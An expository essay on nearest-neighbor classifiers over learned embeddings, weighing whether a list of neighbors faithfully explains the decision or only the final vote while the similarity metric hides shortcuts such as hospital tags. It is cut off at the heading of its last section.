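# Nearest-Neighbor Classifiers on Learned Embeddings: What the Vote Explains and What the Similarity Metric Hides

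## How a neighbor vote over learned embeddings reaches a decision

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new input by finding the most similar examples in a labeled collection and choosing their most common label. A doctor does much the same when judging an unfamiliar mole by the photographs of diagnosed moles that most resemble it. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea to the *Book of Optics*, which Alhazen wrote in the early eleventh century. Fix and Hodges began the statistical analysis in 1951, and in 1967 Cover and Hart showed that, given enough examples, the method makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier.

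Instead of comparing raw inputs, programmers today usually pass each input through a trained neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. They treat two inputs as similar when their embeddings lie close together. A retrieval classifier labels an input by a vote among its neighbors in this space. People use these classifiers to identify plants and sort images of tissue, and researchers also use them to evaluate new image models. They are appealing partly because anyone can check the vote by hand. The network that determines which examples count as similar is much harder to check, and researchers disagree about how much of the decision the vote explains.

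### Embed, rank, count

The query $x$ is the new input, and the stored cases are the labeled training examples kept for comparison. The $i$-th stored case is $x_i$, its label is $y_i$, and the network is $f$.

The program first computes the query's embedding, $z = f(x)$. It computed the embedding of each stored case, $z_i = f(x_i)$, once in advance. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the stored cases' embeddings and labels in a database, not the images.

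In the second step the program ranks the stored cases by embedding similarity, the closeness of their embeddings to the query's. One measure is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, where $m$ runs over the numbers in the embedding:

$$d(z, z_i) = \sqrt{\sum_m (z_m - z_{i,m})^2}$$

Another is cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores the lengths $\lVert z \rVert$ and $\lVert z_i \rVert$ of the two embeddings:

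$$\cos(z, z_i) = \frac{\sum_m z_m z_{i,m}}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z_i \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Its numerator, the dot product, is a third measure and tends to be larger for long embeddings. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 gives $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance, so distance and cosine rank the stored cases in the same order. Without the rescaling, their rankings can differ.

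In the third step the program takes the $k$ most similar stored cases, the neighbors $N_k(x)$, and counts their labels. The plain vote returns the most frequent one:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if neighbor $i$ has label $c$ and 0 if it does not. A weighted vote gives closer neighbors more say:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

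Chen and Shah liken this to an election in which voters have unequal weight. One option in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) is to weight each neighbor by its inverse distance, $w_i = 1/d(z, z_i)$, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. In image recognition the usual weight is $w_i = \exp(\cos(z, z_i)/\tau)$ with $\tau = 0.07$, and *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) applies it to 20 neighbors. With this weight, a neighbor whose cosine similarity is 0.07 higher than another's counts 2.7 times as much, and one whose similarity is 0.21 higher counts 20 times as much, so a few of the 20 neighbors can decide the result.

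Geirhos and colleagues tested several ways of weighting the vote on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the roughly 1.28 million training images as stored cases and embeddings from DinoV2, a network trained without labels. The single nearest neighbor had the right label 81.1% of the time. The plain vote reached 83.2%, and exponential weights raised that by 0.4 points to 83.6%. A simple linear classifier that other researchers had trained on the same kind of embeddings reached 86.3%, so the weighted vote, which can be checked, was 2.7 points less accurate here.

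If $k$ is small, one mislabeled case can change the result, but if $k$ is large, the vote includes cases that have little to do with the query. When $k$ equals the number of stored cases, the plain vote returns the same label for every query. In practice, researchers try several settings and report the most accurate. *Growing to See* (2026), on training image models efficiently, does this with $k$ = 10, 20, 100 and 200, and the retrieval-centric paper also tries two similarity measures and two kinds of weights. The most accurate setting is not necessarily the one whose neighbors a person would pick.

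### Where the embedding comes from

The network $f$ was trained earlier, and none of the three steps involves further training. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) calls the vote "learning-free" because it needs only a store of labeled examples.

Why bother with a network at all? Raw images contain thousands of numbers, and in spaces of so many dimensions even the nearest stored case tends to be far away. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, worked out what an embedding gains and what it can lose. For two classes, they bounded the gap between the vote's error rate and the lowest possible one by a sum of three terms, which grow in proportion to

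$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}, \qquad \varepsilon^{1/4}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of stored cases and $d$ (not a distance here) is the number of dimensions in the embedding. For the function that estimates the class probability from the embedding, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error and $L$ measures how steeply the function changes. More neighbors shrink the $1/\sqrt{k}$ term, and more stored cases or fewer dimensions shrink the middle term. Changing the vote does not affect $\varepsilon$. If the network maps a benign and a malignant image to the same point, the vote cannot distinguish them, however many cases the database holds.

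A common way to train $f$ is contrastive. The trainers supply pairs of inputs that ought to match, and the procedure adjusts the network until matching pairs score higher than the rest. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies this to networks for microscope images of tissue. The training images show the same spots of tissue under different stains and scanners. At each step the procedure takes 900 spots under two such conditions. For each spot, the image of the same spot under the other condition is the match, and the 899 other images under that condition are the non-matches. Apart from some extra weights on the non-matches, the quantity to minimize for spot $i$ is

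$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between spot $i$ under one condition and spot $j$ under the other, and $\tau$ is again 0.07. The loss falls as the match outscores the rest. Stain and scanner are no help in finding the match, because all 900 candidates share them, so the training pushes the network to disregard both.

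The plant-identification system in *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) is instead trained to place photographs of the same species close together. It then takes a weighted vote of a new photograph's 20 nearest neighbors among 1.4 million stored images. It blends this vote with the output of an ordinary classifier, so the neighbors account for only part of its answer. In each case, people decide which inputs should match, and training determines everything else, which is stored in millions of numerical weights.

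A prototype network holds a small set of prototypes for each class and scores the query against all of them, instead of counting the labels of $k$ neighbors. A prototype is a stored case, or a part of one such as an image patch, that the training procedure has chosen or learned to stand for the class. The network combines the scores, usually with learned weights, into a total for each class. The set of prototypes stays fixed after training, whereas a vote over whole stored cases is easier to revise. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 new classes to their database without any training and classified about 87% of the new images correctly, with almost no change on the old ones. Some systems mix the two designs. The model in *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) retrieves eight images, uses them to adjust the query's embedding according to learned attention weights, and then compares the result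 with class prototypes. In one of its published examples, the nearest image looks like the query but belongs to another class, and the model gives it hardly any weight, which a reader could not tell from the eight images alone.

### One query, two metrics

Suppose a program classifies images of lesions as malignant or benign and represents each image as two numbers. The lesion score measures how suspicious the lesion looks, and the hospital tag measures how strongly the image shows a mark left by one hospital's equipment, which is unrelated to the lesion. The query is (0.1, 1.0), a harmless-looking lesion with the full tag. There are five stored cases, and the three nearest to the query vote ($k = 3$).

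In this example, the embedding only multiplies the two features by constants, so every step is visible. One version multiplies them by (1, 3), which stretches the tag, and the other by (3, 1), which stretches the lesion score. Under (1, 3) the query becomes (0.1, 3.0) and case C becomes (0.7, 2.7), so their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.67$. Under (3, 1) they become (0.3, 1.0) and (2.1, 0.9), and the distance is $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.80$. The other distances are computed the same way.

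| Stored case | Label | (lesion score, hospital tag) | Distance to query, features × (1, 3) | Distance to query, features × (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | (0.9, 1.0) | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| B | malignant | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| C | malignant | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.67 | 1.80 |
| D | benign | (0.1, 0) | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| E | benign | (0.2, 0.1) | 2.70 | 0.95 |

Stretching the tag makes C, B and A the nearest cases, and the vote is malignant, 3 to 0. Stretching the lesion score makes E, D and C the nearest, and the vote is benign, 2 to 1. The two votes are equally easy to read. The query, the stored cases, $k$ and the counting rule are the same in both, so the metric alone accounts for the different results.

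Changing how the votes are counted does not remove the problem. Weighting votes by inverse distance changes neither verdict (under (3, 1) benign wins by about 2.05 to 0.55). If $k$ is 5, every stored case votes and the plain count is malignant, 3 to 2, under either scaling, but inverse-distance weights change the (3, 1) result back to benign, by 2.05 to 1.45. Using cosine similarity instead of distance gives malignant, 3 to 0, under both scalings, because the query's embedding points mostly along the tag axis even after the (3, 1) scaling, and the embeddings of A, B and C point closer to that axis than those of D and E. The metric therefore consists of both the network and the similarity measure.

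In a real network, the scaling can't be read off directly because the network combines thousands of features nonlinearly. The effect of a tag shows only indirectly, in which neighbors turn up. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) compared ten networks for tissue images and found an extreme case of this effect in one, Phikon-v2. When the vote got the cancer type wrong, the closest neighbors with the wrong label came from the query's own medical center more than 95% of the time, compared with about 20% if the medical center had no effect on the network's embeddings.

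Accuracy also does not reliably show what the ranking is based on. The contrastive fine-tuning paper retrained seven networks and compared two kinds of neighbor: those with the query's class from another center, and those with another class from the query's center. Among these neighbors, the same-class share rose in all seven networks, by 0.05 to 0.37, while the vote's average accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. The paper also used this share to choose which version of each network to keep, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated, but that does not explain why accuracy barely changed when the neighbors did.

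### Faithful, plausible, spurious

The hospital tag is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical spurious features, and note that their link to the label tends to change when the data come from somewhere else.

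In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, for example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled images from these two by hospital alone put a randomly chosen pneumonia case above a randomly chosen case without it 86% of the time. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from either place. A network trained on both hospitals to detect pneumonia ranked the pneumonia case higher 93.1% of the time on new images from the same two hospitals, and 81.5% of the time on images from the third.

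A spurious correlation can still help prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but one can help predict the other. The hospital is also informative, as long as patients keep coming from the same hospitals in the same proportions.

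An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take this distinction from earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and warn that many researchers blur it. They note that a program trained on human-written explanations can produce convincing text with no guarantee that it matches the model's reasoning. For example, a judge might read such an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the model's real grounds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a reliance on spurious correlations.

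In the example with the stretched tag, "malignant, because the three nearest stored cases are malignant" is a faithful description of the vote. But most readers who saw the three images beside the query would conclude "malignant, because the lesion looks like theirs", which is false, since the query's lesion score is 0.1 and theirs are 0.7 or higher. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. This suits a list of neighbors, which can describe the last step of the computation exactly but omit the ranking that determined the result.

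Some researchers consider a classifier that compares inputs with stored cases interpretable as a whole, while others consider only its vote interpretable. Does a list of neighbors explain why a retrieval classifier reached its decision, or only the final vote count? If the answer depends on the similarity metric, can researchers explain the metric's scores, or replace the metric with one built from features that people can name?

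## The case that classifying by stored examples is interpretable in itself

Some researchers think a list of neighbors explains the decision because it shows the cases the classifier used to compute its answer and is not added afterwards. The best-known advocate of this view is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also helped build several prototype networks.

### What the advocates mean by "interpretable"

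Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses settings such as parole and medicine. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Programmers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and call it an explanation. She wants them to build a model that people can understand in the first place, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

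She gives no single definition of "interpretable" because she thinks each field needs its own. She writes that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts a released defendant will be arrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

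Short rules about pixels would make no sense, so for images Rudin starts from how people explain a classification to each other. Experts point to parts of the picture and say why they matter. On this account, a network is interpretable if it actually decides by comparing parts. Rudin therefore largely accepts the complaint in *No silver bullet* that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition.

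*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classifies handwritten digits by comparing them with prototypes. An encoder compresses each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network measures the squared distance from the encoded image to each of 15 prototypes in the same 40-dimensional space, then combines the distances with learned weights into a score for each digit. A decoder turns the prototypes into images so that people can see them. The paper treats interpretability and transparency as the same thing and claims that the explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes".

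Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, moved from whole images to parts. Their network, ProtoPNet, turns a photograph of a bird into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each region. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is the embedding of a real patch from a training photograph, such as a sparrow's head. For prototype $p_j$ the network finds the closest patch $\tilde{z}$ in the query and computes the score

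$$s_j = \max_{\tilde{z}} \, \log \frac{\lVert \tilde{z} - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert \tilde{z} - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant that keeps the score finite. In the published example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, each score counts with weight 1 toward its own species and −0.5 toward every other. With those weights the two prototypes add 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23 to the total for the clay-colored sparrow, and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 ≈ −0.53 to the total for Brewer's sparrow. Training adjusts the weights later, but a reader can always redo the sum. The authors call the model interpretable "in the sense that it has a transparent reasoning process". The definition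 in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is nearly the same: interpretable models "provide the reasoning process for each prediction".

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, left the trained network as it was and changed how it makes predictions. A network computes in successive stages, or layers, and their program finds the query's 75 nearest training examples separately at each layer $\lambda$. For every possible label $j$ it counts the neighbors that disagree:

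$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \bigl|\{\, i \in N_\lambda(x) : y_i \neq j \,\}\bigr|$$

For each label, it finds the share of several hundred held-out examples whose counts under their correct labels are at least as high as this count. It returns the label with the largest share, and that share is the prediction's credibility. On pictures of letters, a digit classifier's credibility averaged 6%, while the network's ordinary confidence score averaged 33%.

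Papernot and McDaniel define interpretability differently from the Duke researchers. For them it is the ability to construct an explanation that a human observer can easily understand, and neighbors qualify because they are ordinary inputs, such as images, that people can look at. This definition is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues make a claim about the computation, which would hold even if no reader found the prototypes helpful.

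### The cases shown are the cases that voted

Rudin's main argument for preferring such models is that an imitation of a black box can't be completely right. If it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which. Even an imitation with the right outputs can give the wrong reasons. In her example, a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the black box never used. Li and colleagues add that it can be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one classification, none of them correct.

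This argument doesn't apply to a list of neighbors as an explanation of the vote. The metric, $k$ and the stored cases determine a single list, and counting the labels on that list gives the predicted label.

Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, make the same claim for a weighted vote. They worked with NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds that programmers represent as graphs, with nodes joined by links. They trained a network on the graphs, discarded its final classifier, and retrieved the 50 nearest training graphs for each query. A solver then looks for the mixture of neighbors that best reconstructs the query, with no negative amounts:

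$$\min_{\theta \geq 0} \Bigl\lVert \phi(z) - \sum_i \theta_i \, \phi(z_i) \Bigr\rVert^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j \theta_j}$$

Here $\phi$ is a further transformation of the embeddings, and $w_i$ is the weight of neighbor $i$ in the vote. A neighbor that adds nothing beyond the others gets weight 0, so only a few of the 50 affect the vote. The paper presents the result as a transparent, example-based explanation, and it is easier to read than 50 separate votes.

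They also say that the method gives interpretability without a loss of accuracy, but their results support this only in part. With the best saved version of the network, accuracy at one point in training was 82.7% with the weighted neighbors, compared with 77.9% with the ordinary classifier. With the network as it stood at the end of training, the neighbors generally did worse than the classifier, though their weights were just as readable.

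Rudin expects interpretable models to lose little accuracy in general. Many different models are often about equally accurate on the same data, and a large set of them probably includes one that people can follow. The prototype network of Li and colleagues classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% and 99.24% for two versions without prototypes. Papernot and McDaniel's method was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network on three image datasets. These are easy tasks, though. On ImageNet, the weighted vote that Geirhos and colleagues tested was 2.7 points less accurate than a linear classifier. Chen and colleagues matched some of the best bird classifiers only by combining several ProtoPNets, which gives the reader several times as many prototypes to check.

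### Precedent, diagnosis and dispute

People also reason from cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumor with typical images of tumors, and they aim to define interpretability in a way that matches how people describe their own thinking. Because explanations by example are familiar, they take less learning than a list of numerical weights, and a doctor can compare the stored case with the patient's.

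The resemblance to expert reasoning is incomplete, however. A lawyer who cites a precedent has to say which facts make the two cases alike, and in Rudin's own account, experts say why a part mattered. ProtoPNet shows which part of the query matched which part of a training image, but not in what respect they matched. Chen and colleagues claim only that the network's reasoning is "qualitatively similar" to that of ornithologists and physicians, which seems right if they mean the form of the reasoning.

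Neighbors can also show a practitioner that the metric is bad. Chen and Shah recommend looking at the neighbors of each wrong prediction on a validation set (labeled examples held back for checking), which often suggests a better embedding or distance function. They think this matters most in fields such as healthcare, where software has to meet a high burden of proof. In the example with the stretched hospital tag, a harmless-looking lesion had three suspicious-looking neighbors, and a dermatologist might well have asked why. De Jong and colleagues found a problem of this kind in real tissue images when they traced Phikon-v2's wrong neighbors to the query's own medical center. The pattern would have been much harder to see if they had not had a record of each image's center.

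The procedure is weaker when the shortcut gives right answers, because a practitioner who starts from the errors has no reason to open those cases. Chen and Shah note, however, that the neighbors of a correct prediction also show which training cases produced it. Rudin makes a stronger claim about one of the X-ray networks that Zech and colleagues studied, which had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, a reference to the type of machine. She writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained black box. Experimenters can test this claim by planting a shortcut and seeing whether anyone finds it.

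Stock and Cissé had shown that a popular image network labels a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", which raised concerns about bias by skin color. To diagnose the error, Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images in the basketball class. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the predicted label changed to "racket", and the nearest training images in that class all showed white tennis players. They concluded that both the ball and skin color had contributed to the "basketball" label.

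Most of the support for that conclusion comes from the crop. The basketball images shared several things with the photograph, including white clothing and the position of the arms, and nothing in the list shows which of these mattered. The search also covered only the class the network had already chosen, so the ten images would have shown basketball whatever had caused the prediction.

Finally, people can inspect a stored case, dispute it and remove it. Li and colleagues mention Glen Rodriguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of an incorrect COMPAS score. With a vote, anyone can quickly work out what an error changed, without retraining the model. Suppose case C in the lesion example was misdiagnosed. Under the (1, 3) scaling, deleting C brings in E, and the vote is still malignant, 2 to 1. If B was also misdiagnosed, deleting it brings in D, and the vote becomes benign, 2 to 1.

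Papernot and McDaniel similarly propose addressing bias by removing ambiguous training examples or adding new ones, but they leave the testing to future work. Also, if the trainers used case C to train the network, deleting it from the database removes its vote but not its effect on the embedding, so C still has some influence on which other examples vote.

### Guide Labs' formal definition

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of what inherent interpretability requires. It describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained by the company Guide Labs. For any text it produces, the model can identify which input words mattered, which topics contributed, and which training documents resemble the output. It finds these documents by embedding similarity, as a retrieval classifier finds neighbors. Madsen and colleagues call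 this similarity, not causation, because showing that a document influenced the output would require estimating what the model would have done had it been trained without that document. They consider the retrieved documents meaningful when the similarity scores come from the model's own representation, which is always the case when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the prediction.

A retrieval classifier meets this criterion because its only embedding is the one that ranks the cases. It also goes further than Steerling-8B because the votes of the retrieved cases determine its prediction, whereas Steerling-8B generates its text without using the retrieved documents.

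Under this definition, a model is inherently interpretable only with respect to a particular kind of explanation, a set of interventions (changes someone might make to test the explanation), and a verbal description of each thing the explanation refers to. Madsen and colleagues say that meeting the definition does not make the whole model understandable. They illustrate the definition with explanations by input words and by topics, but it is easy to apply to a neighbor vote if the intervention is deleting a stored case.

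| Condition | What it requires | In a neighbor vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The things the explanation refers to are part of the computation that produces the output | Met, since the program counts the neighbors' labels |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$ | Met with $\xi = 0$, if the network stays fixed |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such interventions | Probably met, since the vote works with any set of stored cases |
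| Interpretation | The description in words is accurate | Open, since the list comes without a description |
| Coverage | The things referred to account for at least a set fraction of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Met for the count, but the ranking is unreported |

The first three conditions make up what Madsen and colleagues call causal faithfulness, and the other two make up semantic faithfulness. Their example of causal faithfulness without semantic faithfulness is a variable inside a model that is labeled "sports" but also encodes gender. The explanation can predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable and still mislead, because the label is incomplete. The three malignant neighbors in the lesion example mislead in the same way, even though deleting them has exactly the effect the vote predicts.

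### What the reader has to know about "similar"

The case for interpretability therefore depends on the metric's similarity matching what the reader means by "similar". Chen and colleagues argue that a high score means some patch of the query lies very close to the prototype in embedding space, which "in turn means" that the patch contains a similar concept. The closeness follows from how the score is calculated, but the claim about concepts is a hypothesis about what the network has learned.

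Li and colleagues offer some support for it, because their decoder is a continuous function, so two very close embeddings should produce similar-looking images. But continuity does not establish how close the embeddings must be, and it concerns the decoder's reconstructions, which may lack details of the originals. ProtoPNet has no decoder. Its training favors embeddings that place some patch of each photograph near a prototype of its own species and keep its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The only labels are species names, so a distinctive background would satisfy the procedure as well as a distinctive head. Chen and colleagues removed much of the background by cropping the photographs to the bird, which helps in this case but depends on someone foreseeing the problem.

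Some of the same researchers later changed the design to make "similar" more definite. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one, so that a reader can see, for example, that they are all the same shade of blue. This narrows down what the prototype stands for if the common feature is visible and the reader picks the right one.

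An experiment on compounds by Bolević and colleagues shows how that can fail. The only information their network received about each node was its number of links. A chemist comparing a compound with its neighbors would naturally look at their atoms and might find a convincing resemblance, but the network had no information about which atoms they were.

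## The case that only the vote is explained

The chemist could follow that vote correctly and still be wrong about why the classifier retrieved those compounds. Critics think every retrieval classifier has this problem. They agree that a list of neighbors shows the vote exactly, but they don't think it explains the whole decision.

### The argument in five steps

A retrieval classifier applies three functions in turn:

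$$\hat{y}(x) = V\bigl(R(f(x), f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))\bigr)$$

The network $f$ produces the embeddings, $R$ ranks the stored cases and keeps the $k$ most similar, and $V$ counts their labels.

1. The label depends only on the neighbors (and, in a weighted vote, on their similarity scores), because $V$ has no other input.
2. The neighbors depend only on the embeddings, because $R$ has no other input.
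3. The embeddings come from $f$, a deep network with millions of weights that nobody can read.
4. A list of neighbors gives the output of $R$, so a reader can recompute $V$. It contains nothing about how $f$ arrived at the embeddings.
5. The list is therefore a faithful explanation of $V$ only.

Steps 1 to 3 restate how the program works. $R$ causes no difficulty either, since any programmer can check the code, even though sorting a million distances takes a computer. Advocates of the first view would dispute step 4, because the neighbors are images and a reader can see what they have in common with the query. But the list of neighbors shows only how each one voted, not why $f$ placed it near the query, so the reader has to guess. In the lesion example, the obvious guess was that the lesions looked alike, but the images shared only a hospital tag.

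### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information after the fact but may not reveal the mechanism. He divided transparency into three senses, and the vote and the network differ greatly in how well they satisfy them.

| Sense | What Lipton requires | The vote, given the neighbors | The network that places them |
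|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through every calculation in reasonable time | Yes, if $k$ is small | No |
| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Yes, since these are labels and counts | No, since the numbers in an embedding have no names |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training procedure, for example that it will reach a single solution | Yes, since the vote needs no training | No |

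Later writers kept the names but loosened the third sense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, defines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand the process by which the model gets from input to output. It also treats every simulatable model as decomposable, and every decomposable model as algorithmically transparent.

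According to the survey, how transparent a nearest-neighbor classifier is depends on its features, number of neighbors and distance function. A person can simulate the classifier if all three are simple, but not if $k$ is very large. If the features or distance function are complex, the classifier is also not decomposable, and only its "algorithmic operations" remain transparent. A deep embedding makes the distance function about as complex as it can be, so the survey and the critics reach the same conclusion. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise uses nearest neighbors as its example of algorithmic transparency, because the procedure of finding the most similar example and copying its class is clear.

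The survey also has a table of which kinds of model need a separate, post-hoc explanation. It lists one as "not needed" for nearest neighbors and "needed" for deep networks, which fail all three senses. A retrieval classifier belongs in both rows. Someone who reads only the nearest-neighbor row will conclude that the classifier needs no separate explanation, and some of the literature encourages this. *Explainable AI* (2021), another survey, lists nearest neighbors among the methods that satisfy all three senses, although its own definition of decomposability excludes models with complex input features.

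Even without a network, a list of neighbors can explain little. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) call the traditional view that these classifiers are "self-interpretable" overly simplistic, because each neighbor may have hundreds of features and the list doesn't show which ones matter. They look instead for a sufficient reason, a set of the query's features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take, and for the smallest change that would flip the label. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a handwritten digit as 4 because its nearest neighbor is a 4, and changing 13 of the 784 pixels changes the label to 9.

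The lesion example shows how much this can add. Suppose both features range from 0 to 1. If the features are multiplied by (1, 3), the query's tag of 1.0 is a sufficient reason for "malignant", because the query is within 0.9 of A, B and C and at least 2.7 from D and E, whatever its lesion score. If they are multiplied by (3, 1), the lesion score of 0.1 is a sufficient reason for "benign", whatever the tag. Either fact would alert a dermatologist at once, but the list of neighbors doesn't include them.

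These reasons are readable because the two features have names. If the features are the thousand numbers of an embedding, a sufficient reason might consist of the 17th, the 203rd and the 640th, which would mean nothing to anyone. Stating it in pixels would require reasoning backward through the network. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also NP-hard, as Barceló and colleagues prove, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance. For $k = 1$, however, their programs handled hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases in under two minutes.

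### Attaching a vote to any black box

Another way to argue for the critics' view is to take a classifier that everyone agrees is opaque and give it a readable vote. The example here is illustrative, though researchers have published a similar one.

Let $g$ be any network that computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Use the list of scores as the embedding, so that $z = g(x)$, and store the training examples with the labels that $g$ gives them. Let $m$ be the query's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The label can change only where two scores are equal, and the nearest such point is at a distance of $m/\sqrt{2}$. So if

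$$d(z, z_i) < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{for every neighbor } i,$$

then all the neighbors have the query's label, and the vote unanimously agrees with $g$. If the scores are probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the margin is 0.8 and the neighbors can be up to 0.57 away. With many stored cases they will usually be much closer than that, so the vote and $g$ can differ only on queries near a boundary. Keeping the true labels instead changes little if $g$ makes almost no errors on its training data.

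Suppose $g$ ignores the lesion and computes the probability of malignancy as 0.1 + 0.8 × tag. The query, A and B get 0.90, C gets 0.82, E gets 0.18 and D gets 0.10. The three nearest cases are A, B and C, the same list that the tag-stretching metric produced, and the vote is malignant, 3 to 0. A reader can check every vote, but the program ignored the lesion.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, recommend a version of this for explaining networks. They pair an opaque network with a nearest-neighbor program that uses the same data and the feature weights the network has learned. They use the network to make the prediction and the neighbors to explain it. They had found 21 earlier systems of this kind in a literature that goes back more than 25 years. A later way of weighting the features, described in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), in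 effect retrieves cases that the network puts in the same class as the query, so the neighbors support the prediction whether or not it is right.

Such neighbors can still be informative. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training cases were images labeled 0 that looked like cursive sixes, and the error made sense once people saw these images.

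Some networks already classify by something like comparison with stored points. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports what happened when training continued after networks had stopped making errors on their training data. Across three network designs and seven datasets, the last-layer embeddings of each class gathered around their average, and the final classifier came to act like a rule that picks the class with the nearest average. An ordinary network classifier can thus be close to a prototype classifier with one prototype per class, yet few people would call it interpretable for that reason. Nearly complete collapse would also make the list of neighbors less informative, because all the stored cases of a class would have almost the same embedding and tiny differences would decide which ones appeared.

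In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) compared networks with nearest-neighbor classifiers at various layers. They found that the two behaved alike only when the network did not overfit its training data.

In a retrieval classifier the vote produces the label, so removing a disputed case can change it, whereas the network in a twin system would give the same label without the neighbors. This difference gives advocates a good answer to the attachment argument. But programmers could gain the same advantage for the network $g$ by discarding its answer and using the vote. The labels would hardly change, and nobody would know any more about why $g$ scored two lesions alike.

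### Three replies

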